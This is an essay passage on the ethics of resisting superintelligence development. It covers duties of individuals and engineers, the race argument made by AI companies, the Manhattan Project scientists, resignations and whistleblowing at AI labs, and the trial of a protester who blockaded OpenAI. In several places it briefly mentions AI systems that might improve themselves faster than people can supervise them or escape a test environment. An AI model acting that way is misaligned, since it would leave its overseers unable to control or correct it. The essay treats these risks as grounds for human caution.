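In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Many readers thought he asked far too much. That objection is stronger when the threat is extinction rather than famine, because almost nothing a person could give up is comparable to eight billion lives.

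It is fairer to compare what a campaigner gives up with what her own work achieves. If another weekend's work saved even one life in expectation, Singer's principle would require her to give up that weekend, and the one after it. She could stop when further work achieved too little or left her too exhausted to be useful, so the principle would allow her some joy, but only because it made her a better campaigner.

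Schwenkenbecher draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin for a less demanding standard. Larger gains can justify larger sacrifices, but nobody has to give up something of disproportionate moral worth. She would also judge each person's sacrifice separately, so a campaign couldn't justify ruining one member's life by pointing out that the average burden is small. But when the gain is humanity's survival, a defender of Singer can say that no sacrifice is disproportionate.

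People who believe in an imperfect duty have to accept that a person may sometimes keep a weekend for herself, even if working would have saved a life in expectation. But nobody may let a child drown in order to enjoy a weekend, and Julia Nefsky and Sergio Tenenbaum argue that rejecting Singer's principle isn't enough to answer his comparison with a drowning child (in a chapter of *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2024).

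One answer is that rescuing a child from a pond is soon over. If a woman found children drowning in the same pond every day for 40 years, people would expect her to rescue many of them, demand a fence and ask her neighbours to take turns, but few would expect her to spend every waking hour beside the pond. An imperfect duty to resist similarly requires serious, continuing effort but leaves room for a job, friends and other causes.

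Lichtenberg shows that even a duty merely not to harm anyone is now demanding. Ordinary purchases can contribute to climate change or support sweatshops, and avoiding all such harms would take constant attention. A person determined to have no part in AI would have to check her pension, her bank and the software she uses at work.

Organisations have weaker grounds than individuals for objecting that a duty demands too much. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins argues that the duties of states, businesses and other collective agents are never too demanding for them. If she is right, an AI company can't justify continuing a dangerous project on the grounds that stopping would bankrupt it. Its cleaners and junior staff might still lose their livelihoods, so a government that closes the company has good reason to help them.

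Poverty reduces what a person owes. Lawford-Smith compares shares in a group's duty with charity, where the poor needn't give as much as the rich. A day labourer who gives ten hours may lose a week's food, while a salaried lawyer may lose only some leisure. Kahn would allow exemptions for people in need, as long as there aren't so many exemptions that the effort fails.

Caring for dependants can also excuse someone from resisting. A man who looks after his disabled mother every evening can't postpone her care until a treaty is signed, and he may have no time left to give. Having children is a weaker excuse, because the children are among the people in danger.

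Ignorance excuses people who couldn't reasonably have known better. As Lawford-Smith points out, a person has no duty to rescue a child from her swimming pool if she has no way of knowing the child is there. The Kenyan farmer may never have heard of superintelligence, and if so, she does nothing wrong by failing to resist it. A voter who avoids the news because it might oblige him to act has a much weaker excuse, and an engineer who builds these systems has almost none.

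## Duties of the people who build the technology

An engineer at an AI company can read test results that outsiders never see and is better able to judge what they mean, which gives her a reason to warn people. Unlike the farmer, she also helps create the danger, so she can't rely on Quinn's view that failing to help is easier to justify than harming. And because few people can do her job, losing her would hurt a company more than losing one letter would hurt a treaty campaign, so whatever she does is more likely to make a difference.

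These reasons don't apply equally to every employee. A cook in the company canteen may know no more about AI than the farmer does, and the company could replace him in a week. A chief executive may understand the mathematics less well than her engineers do, but she can cancel the project.

### Taking part and making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Some 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm killed about 25,000 people. The city would have burned even with one fewer plane, so each airman could truthfully say that he had made hardly any difference. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for the destruction because he intentionally did his part in a shared plan.

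On the rival view, people are responsible only for the difference they make. This ties responsibility to what a person can control, so an airman isn't to blame for deaths he couldn't have prevented. But it seems to imply that even if the raid was wrong, hardly anyone below the commanders did wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that accomplices do make a difference, but through what other people do. A man who lends a burglar a ladder has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could have borrowed one next door.

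If premise 2 is right, the wrong lies in imposing the risk, and AI researchers intend to build the system that imposes it. On Kutz's account they can therefore be complicit even if the system turns out to be harmless, provided that the company had no justification for taking the risk. They might object that hardly any of them want to kill anyone, whereas the airmen meant to destroy a city, but the argument doesn't require an intent to kill.

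Taking part in a wrong can sometimes be justified, though. Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the German war effort, and used them to save more than a thousand Jews. He took part in something evil, but it would have been much worse if he had refused. Participation still needs a strong justification, such as the lives Schindler saved by staying, and "it would have happened anyway" is not enough by itself.

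### George and the weapons laboratory

George, the chemist who could turn down a job developing weapons, faces a harder choice in the full story that Bernard Williams published in 1973. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife has to support their small children. The older chemist who offers to get him the job says that if George refuses, it will go to someone without scruples who would push the research along faster, and admits that this is partly why he wants George to have it.

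A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. He also thought that a man who must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful no longer has a life of his own.

Another weakness of the utilitarian case is that George slows the research only if he does the job less well than his rival would. He would therefore have to disappoint his employer every day and hide why. An AI researcher who joins a company to hold it back is in the same position, unless she can persuade her colleagues openly.

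An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company does a little good if the field is short of skilled people, even when somebody else takes the job. The company hires the next candidate, who leaves another post, perhaps at a rival, and that firm then needs someone too. Eventually either a newcomer enters the industry or a post stays empty. Where skilled people are scarce, which is also where an engineer's skills are most valuable, some posts will stay empty.

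### The laboratories' version

Companies use George's dilemma to defend a much larger decision. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this.

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever our company does.
2. How dangerous it is will depend largely on who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be first.
4. By competing, we reduce the total danger.

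So we should build it.

The first premise may be true for each company but not for all of them together. Each developer treats its rivals' progress as inevitable, but that progress depends on decisions by people making the same argument. If all of them would stop once they were sure the others would, they face an assurance problem, and the remedy is a verifiable agreement. If even one capable developer would continue regardless, the premise is stronger, and only outside force could stop that developer.

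Every competitor can assert the third premise. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong, and the one that most overrates its own care may be the most eager to go ahead. One of the five may still be right, but it can't expect outsiders to take its word for it, so it should let independent inspectors compare it with its rivals.

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a new competitor can make everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if it had no competitors. A careful company, with a 10% chance of causing extinction, would have a one-in-three chance of winning if it joined the race. If joining didn't change either company's risk, it would lower the overall chance of extinction to about 16.7%. But if hurrying added more than about 3.3 percentage points to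 each company's risk, joining would make extinction more likely.

| What the careful company does | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Joins, and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Joins, and haste raises both risks by a fifth | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| Joins, and haste raises both risks by half | 15% | 30% | 25% |

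With these numbers, a company twice as safe as its rival does no good by competing if haste raises the danger by as little as a fifth. Companies reply that the table omits other advantages of being a leading developer, which can do safety research on the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable, and get legislators to listen. These advantages are real, but a company must stay near the front to keep them, which gives it a reason to hurry.

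If a company sincerely believes it must build superintelligence because its rivals are building it, then its reason disappears if they stop. It therefore ought to press for binding rules on everyone, including itself. If it resists such rules, its real reason for building is probably something else, such as profit.

### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb and thought only the threat of an Allied one could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt. He asked to leave the project and was gone by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

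The Allies had been racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, but Germany had given up. Rotblat saw that he no longer had a justification for working on the bomb, while most of his colleagues found new reasons to continue. In a 1985 essay he recalled that some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

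As far as historians have noticed, Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project didn't delay the bomb. It couldn't influence anyone either, because he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His later work achieved more. From 1957 he helped lead the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

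Other scientists stayed and objected. In June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. A panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that a demonstration was unlikely to end the war, and the government rejected the proposal.

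A month later Leo Szilard, another of the seven, circulated a petition to President Truman. Szilard had helped start the bomb project in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic weapons unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

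Resigning, advising and petitioning all failed to change what happened in the summer of 1945, largely because secrecy meant the scientists could appeal only to officials who had already made up their minds. Once they could speak in public, their lobbying helped to put American atomic energy under civilian rather than military control in 1946. The scientists had also objected very late. By July 1945 the government had a working weapon and no longer needed most of the people who were asking it to wait.

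### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees that presents itself as unusually careful. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

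Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Coxon's reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. Coxon thinks that trying to make superintelligence safe at top speed would require "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better course. He lacks that confidence because he thinks agreements between American companies have become more feasible. He also suggests that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

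Coxon was thus rejecting the first premise of the laboratories' argument more than the third. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN existing systems can't end humanity, but that he fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. His first thought was only that he couldn't "be part of this anymore", a reason Kutz would recognise.

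Some supporters of rapid AI development dismissed the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon's finances give that claim little support, since he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he may yet profit from the race he condemns.

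The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, said something similar, and neither man resigned. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports Marks's view that commercial incentives and less cautious competitors keep companies in the race, and that the industry's tentative plan is to build AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's models.

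Many outsiders find it hard to understand why people who believe the technology is dangerous keep building it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from people who were staying more shocking than the resignation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. But a trap better explains why a company continues than why an employee does. Hubinger could leave tomorrow and Anthropic would still be in the race, so he needs a reason of his own for staying.

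### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies jointly published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" such research, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports.

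A copy of the list made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

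It didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Signing therefore didn't commit anyone to give anything up, which may be why so many executives signed. It asked for less than Szilard's petition, which asked his government not to use a weapon it had just tested unless Japan rejected published surrender terms.

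The statement is still useful as assurance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI companies may need to slow down but that none can do so alone. Staff who know that hundreds of people at rival firms share their worries have less reason to believe that restraint would be pointless. Employees of Google and OpenAI made the same point in a letter urging limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that dividing companies through fear "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

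The signatories also resemble Held's bystanders much more closely than humanity does. Most of them gave their names, they share an aim, and they can easily contact one another. If Schwenkenbecher is right about joint duties, they may already share a duty to do something harder than signing, such as agreeing to all refuse to train a self-improving system until a public body has approved it. Such a conditional pledge would protect each of them from giving up her job for nothing.

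### Leaving or staying to influence

Leaving ends a person's part in the project and may make her warnings more believable. Mint reports that Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views. Within days, the heads of rival companies were calling for a slower pace. Rotblat, who had to keep quiet, had no such effect. But few resignations attract this much attention, and they will attract less as more people resign. Someone who leaves to protect the public, and not just to avoid taking part, should therefore think about what she will say and to whom.

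The case for staying is strongest for people whose work makes the systems safer. If Hubinger's research lowered the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point more than his replacement's would, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. He can also speak with an authority that few outsiders have. Coxon's case for staying was weaker because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable no matter who does it.

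These kinds of work overlap. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas. Managers can also move a safety researcher to other work and dismiss her if she refuses. If her research raises the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the expected loss is the same 80,000 lives. She can be fairly sure that the stakes are large without knowing whether her work raises or lowers the risk.

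Money makes this harder to judge honestly. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one participant says he doesn't notice the cost to the company affecting him when he argues internally for expensive precautions. Another answers that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Neither can prove the point. But someone who stays to influence the company can guard against self-deception by listing in advance what would make her leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether influence is still her reason for staying. The list might include the company abandoning a safety commitment, or proof that its rivals had stopped.

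Executives can rely less on the argument from influence because they already have influence. An engineer may say that she can't stop a training run, but a chief executive who says so means that her investors might replace her or that a competitor might overtake the company. She can at least test whether either would happen by publicly offering to stop if named rivals do the same and inspectors confirm it.

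### Blowing the whistle

An insider who knows of a specific danger that her company is hiding has a third option, which is to speak out. In 2024, according to The Hill, thirteen current and former staff of leading AI companies wrote that, without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people" who could hold the companies accountable. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out.

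The business ethicist Richard De George proposed that an employee may go public if her company's product threatens serious harm and she has already told her superiors and exhausted the company's internal procedures. She is obliged to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change. The last requirement looks too strict when the danger is extinction, since even a modest chance of preventing it would justify a good deal of trouble. The evidence requirement is more reasonable, because a false alarm could ruin innocent colleagues.

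Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower, saying he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private. Most people who fear superintelligence are probably in a similar position. The companies have openly announced what they are trying to build, so there may be nothing to expose except a hidden test result or a broken promise.

American law only partly protects AI employees who report dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who warned officials that a model might escape from its test environment could therefore be unprotected, because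 no law forbids building such a model.

California's SB 53 covers warnings about AI safety, but only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Extinction meets that test, but an employee may notice only a small fault and be unable to show that it could lead to harm on that scale. A federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in 2025 would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

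Companies can also make silence a condition of keeping money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he had no guarantee of that when he refused. Weak protection doesn't cancel a duty to warn of a grave danger, though it makes people less blameworthy for keeping quiet. It also gives legislators a duty to strengthen that protection, which they could do easily.

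### A duty to refuse

A duty to refuse dangerous work is easier to defend than a duty of the whole public to resist. The argument for it needs the first three premises and some account of complicity, but not premise 4, since nobody needs a special reason to stop wronging people. It also avoids most of the trouble with premise 5, because an engineer can fulfil the duty completely by resigning, whether or not anyone follows her, whereas a campaigner depends on many other people.

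The researcher's personal losses from refusing the work are also a weaker excuse. People may decline to rescue a stranger if it would ruin them, but they usually may not harm one to keep a salary. George's poor health and hungry children would make anyone reluctant to blame him, but a well-paid researcher with offers from other industries doesn't have that excuse.

Refusal is fairly safe even if the person refusing is mistaken. A saboteur who overestimates the danger can impose his error on everyone. If an engineer makes the same error and resigns, the project continues unless many of her colleagues independently decide to resign too.

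The duty has limits. It doesn't bind people who have examined the evidence and reasonably think the risk is negligible, or those who, like Schindler, actually protect people by taking part. It also may not cover every job at an AI company. Coxon and Hubinger both think that present models pose little or no danger of extinction, so an engineer might say that she will work on these and refuse only when the company tries to build a system that can improve itself. That position is defensible, but the physicists in Chicago show its weakness. The company uses the money and knowledge it gains from each model to build the next one, and it may no longer need her by the time she refuses. She would do better to tell her employer now which work she will refuse.

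An engineer who resigns no longer takes part in the wrong, but she and everyone else remain in danger. She then has the same duties as other citizens, and probably more, because she can explain to legislators what most citizens have no way of knowing.

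## Lawbreaking and the limits of resistance

An engineer who resigns or a farmer who writes to her government breaks no law. But Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, went to jail in August 2026 for taking part in a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. Even someone who accepts a duty to resist dangerous technologies may doubt that the duty could permit breaking the law, let alone require it.

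### Rawls's conditions

Rawls, who argued that people have a natural duty of justice to help create just institutions, also wrote the best-known defence of civil disobedience. He saw it as a way for a minority in a fairly just democracy to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. He therefore thought it had to be public and non-violent, and that protesters should accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general.

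In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls set three conditions for civil disobedience. The injustice must be substantial and clear, which usually meant a violation of basic liberties or equal opportunity. The protesters, or others on their side, must already have made sincere appeals through normal politics and failed. And if many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should coordinate so that their combined protests don't destroy respect for the law. Rawls thought that someone who meets all three conditions has a right to disobey, but should still ask whether doing so would be wise.

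A risk of extinction is substantial, but it is harder to call the risk from AI clear, because it depends on forecasts that experts dispute. When a law stops black citizens from voting, anyone can read it and see the injustice. Rawls was reluctant to allow civil disobedience over economic policy for a similar reason, since people often can't tell whether a complicated policy is unjust. An AI protester therefore has a stronger case if she complains that nobody asked the public, which anyone can check, than if she complains about the size of the risk.

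Protesters can easily meet the coordination condition while only a few dozen of them are blocking doors. Most of the argument is about whether they must try legal methods first.

### Bertrand Russell's week in prison

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought legal methods were too slow to prevent a nuclear war. In 1960 he resigned as president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which kept to lawful marches, and helped found the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-downs in London. In September 1961, when Russell was 89, a magistrate sent him to Brixton Prison for a week after he refused to promise good behaviour.

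In articles and speeches that year, Russell argued that if governments carried on as they were, a nuclear war would probably start sooner or later, perhaps by accident. He also answered the objection that citizens of a democracy should persuade voters instead of breaking the law. Voters couldn't judge the danger, he said, because officials misled them and most newspapers repeated the official view. He treated lawbreaking largely as a form of publicity, since the arrest of a famous old man got much more coverage than reasoned argument did.

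It is doubtful that legal means had failed by then. The lawful movement had its greatest success in October 1960, weeks before the Committee of 100 began its work, when the Labour Party's conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. The party reversed the decision a year later, so Russell's supporters can say he was right not to rely on it. Russell was also a poor example of Rawls's appeal to a shared sense of justice. In April 1961 he told an audience in Birmingham that President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were much more wicked than Hitler.

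Russell's point about publicity applied better to AI in early 2025 than it does now. Newspapers have reported the danger constantly since the summer of 2026, and Coxon reached millions of people by resigning and writing a post. Someone who breaks the law today to warn the public that AI might be dangerous is telling most people what they have already heard.

### When time is short

Rawls allowed an exception to the condition that legal means be tried first. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, he thought, nobody could expect the minority to begin with ordinary politics. A risk of extinction may seem to deserve the same exception. Suppose that a treaty on superintelligence would take five years to negotiate, and that a company might build a dangerous system in two. Campaigners who wait to see whether legal means fail will find out too late to try anything else.

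But members of the banned religion immediately get what the law denies them when they break it by praying, while people who block a company's door delay its work by a few hours at most. A blockade can do more good only by persuading voters and officials, who then have to pass a law at the usual speed. So besides showing that time is short, protesters need reason to think that breaking the law would persuade people faster than a lawful protest in the same place.

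Urgency therefore weakens Rawls's condition without removing it. Nobody has to wait until every legal method has failed, especially when other people have spent years trying them. But in late 2026, Congress has a bill before it and most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so it is hard to argue that the legal route is closed.

### The necessity defence

A protester who accepts Rawls's account admits that she broke the law and says she was right to. One who pleads necessity goes further and says she committed no crime, because she was preventing something worse. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity must show that six things are each more likely true than not.

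| What the defendant must prove | The hiker | Someone who blocks an AI company's door |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | She would have frozen that night | She can't say when the harm would come, or be sure that it would |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | The nearest open house was ten miles away | She could have protested on the pavement or lobbied legislators |
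| She didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided | She broke a window | A chained exit could kill people in a fire, but extinction would be far worse |
| She actually believed that her act was necessary | She did | She probably did |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Almost anyone would | Many reasonable people fear AI, but few think that a locked door will stop it |
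| She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency | She hadn't, unless she ignored a storm warning | She hadn't |

Protesters who plead necessity usually fail to show that there was an emergency, that they had no legal alternative, or that what they did was connected to preventing the harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered a protest in which about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador, and splashed fake blood on the walls. The court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the defendants argue necessity. It also ruled out the defence for all "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not itself the target of their protest.

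The court gave three reasons. A lawful government policy can't count as a harm under this defence. Splashing blood in a tax office does nothing by itself to stop a war, because someone else would still have to change the policy. And if Congress could change the policy, protesters always have the legal alternative of asking it to do so.

The last reason is somewhat weak, because the court treated lobbying as an adequate alternative whether or not it had any realistic chance of working. It wouldn't expect the hiker to rely on a rescue service that never answers the phone. But the rule has a purpose. American protesters who blockaded abortion clinics also pleaded necessity, and they were as sincere as anyone who fears AI. If juries could acquit people whenever they shared their objection to a policy, each side could ignore the laws it had failed to change.

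The House of Lords reached a similar result on different grounds in *R v Jones* (2006). The defendants had broken into military bases, or tried to, to hinder the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They relied mainly on an English statute that lets people use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and argued that the invasion was the international crime of aggression. The Lords held that aggression was not a crime in English domestic law, so the statute didn't apply. Lord Hoffmann added that citizens of a working democracy can't normally use force to enforce their own view of the law, however honestly they hold it.

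But he also said that conscientious disobedience had a "long and honourable history" in Britain, and described a sort of bargain. Protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalties. In return, the police and courts act with restraint, and the courts take sincere motives into account at sentencing, even though those motives do not make a protester innocent.

The necessity defence is harder to rule out for a blockade of an AI company than for a protest at a tax office, because the blockade targets the people doing the dangerous work. *Schoon* also doesn't bind California's state courts. Kaufmyn's lawyers therefore had some reason to try the defence.

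### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that police told them they were on private property and could continue protesting on the pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cut the chain and cited them. Prosecutors later charged Kaufmyn, one of the protesters, with four misdemeanours.

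Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned a necessity defense and had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and said she was willing to accept the consequences. Other Stop AI members had been arrested since 2024, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

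Her main expert witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, he explained how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. His testimony bears on whether a reasonable person would fear AI, but it does little to show that there was an emergency that Saturday or that Kaufmyn had no legal alternative. A juror could have believed all of it and still convicted her, since the police had offered her an alternative a few feet away.

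The jury found her guilty on all four counts, which the district attorney listed as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. But Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Mishaan as saying that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", which leaves three convictions. Reports of the case differ because of this dismissal, and NDTV still included business interference when it covered her jailing in August.

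The jury also seems to have considered necessity, which the defendants in *Schoon* never got a jury to do. NDTV quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, as saying that the jury rejected the defence. The Israeli news site ynet similarly reports in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that jurors weren't persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Neither report gives the judge's instructions, so readers can't tell which of the six elements she failed to prove.

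In June 2026 Judge Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which credit for time in custody reduced to seven. She began serving them on 14 August, aged 69. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, a restriction Mishaan said she would challenge. Supporters called her jail sentence the first for a protest against AI, and Krueger suggested that people might one day remember her as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

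Kaufmyn's protest fits Rawls's definition well. She acted openly, hurt nobody, stayed to face the police, and later reported to jail. Her not-guilty plea doesn't change that, because a person can accept a court's authority and still argue her case before it. Her protest is weakest on the condition about legal means. By the time she was sentenced, Stop AI had begun demonstrating at City Hall because, as she put it, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", which was already true in February 2025.

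### What an acquittal proves

British juries have been more lenient toward climate protesters. In November 2026 a London jury cleared five members of Extinction Rebellion of conspiracy to commit criminal damage. Protesters had broken windows and glued posters to walls at the headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers during the heatwave of July 2022. The defendants waited more than four years for a verdict, partly because the court was overbooked on the day the trial was due to begin, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025).

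Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense* (2026) reports that a British jury acquitted climate protesters, but the verdict may not mean that the jury accepted what a Californian jury rejected. One of the defendants, Alison Fleming, says that prosecutors charged them all with conspiracy "despite not having any evidence of this". Jurors who agreed with her would have had to acquit even if they disapproved of the protesters. Neither she nor the group says that the jury heard a necessity defence. Fleming hopes that the verdict shows the public is harder to mislead about the climate, but it may show only that the prosecution failed to prove an agreement.

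Other acquittals are better evidence of sympathy. Six health workers cracked windows at the London headquarters of the bank JP Morgan during the same heatwave. A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2024, and another jury unanimously acquitted them in February 2026. Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* reports that the court had withdrawn every legal defence before the first trial. According to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, jurors heard that the group had first written to the bank's leaders and held protests. One barrister compared them with the suffragettes who broke windows to win the vote. The jury therefore heard the Rawlsian argument that the group had tried lawful methods, even though it had no legal force.

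The Ecologist's *That Ceaușescu moment* celebrates several such verdicts. In 2021, for example, a jury acquitted seven people who had targeted the oil company Shell, after the judge told jurors that five of the seven had no defence in law. English juries can do this because nobody can punish them for a verdict or make them explain it.

Some protesters have also used a legal defence other than necessity. English law protects a person who damages property in the honest belief that its owner would have consented if they had known the circumstances. Garden Court Chambers' *Protestors acquitted of conspiracy to throw paint* describes ten people who targeted the offices of charities, political parties and trade unions, and argued that these organisations would have agreed to the damage if they had fully understood the climate emergency. The Court of Appeal largely ruled out this defence in 2024,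 when it held that a protester's views about climate change are not among the relevant circumstances. Judges now tell juries that a good motive isn't enough, and one quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Sledgehammer-wielding Palestine Action supporters guilty of £1m criminal damage* said that the defendants' motivations "do not provide them with a defence".

An acquittal can therefore mean that the prosecution lacked evidence, that a technical defence worked, or that jurors liked the defendants, none of which shows that the protest was right. Nor does a conviction show that it was wrong. In 1873 a judge ordered a jury to find Susan B. Anthony guilty of illegal voting, and hardly anyone now thinks that she did wrong. Kaufmyn's jury decided that her reasons didn't meet a legal test designed for emergencies such as being caught in a blizzard, and it didn't have to decide whether OpenAI was wronging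 her.

Verdicts still have some moral relevance. The legal test is whether there was another way and whether the act could prevent the harm, and these are good moral questions too. Jurors are also ordinary people who have spent days listening to both sides. If 12 of them hear an expert describe the danger and still think a blockade was the wrong response, a protester has some reason to reconsider.

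### Hunger strikes and a charge of inconsistency

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about how far to go in resisting it. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, met another of its activists through the group PauseAI. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that both men favoured civil resistance, which PauseAI doesn't allow.

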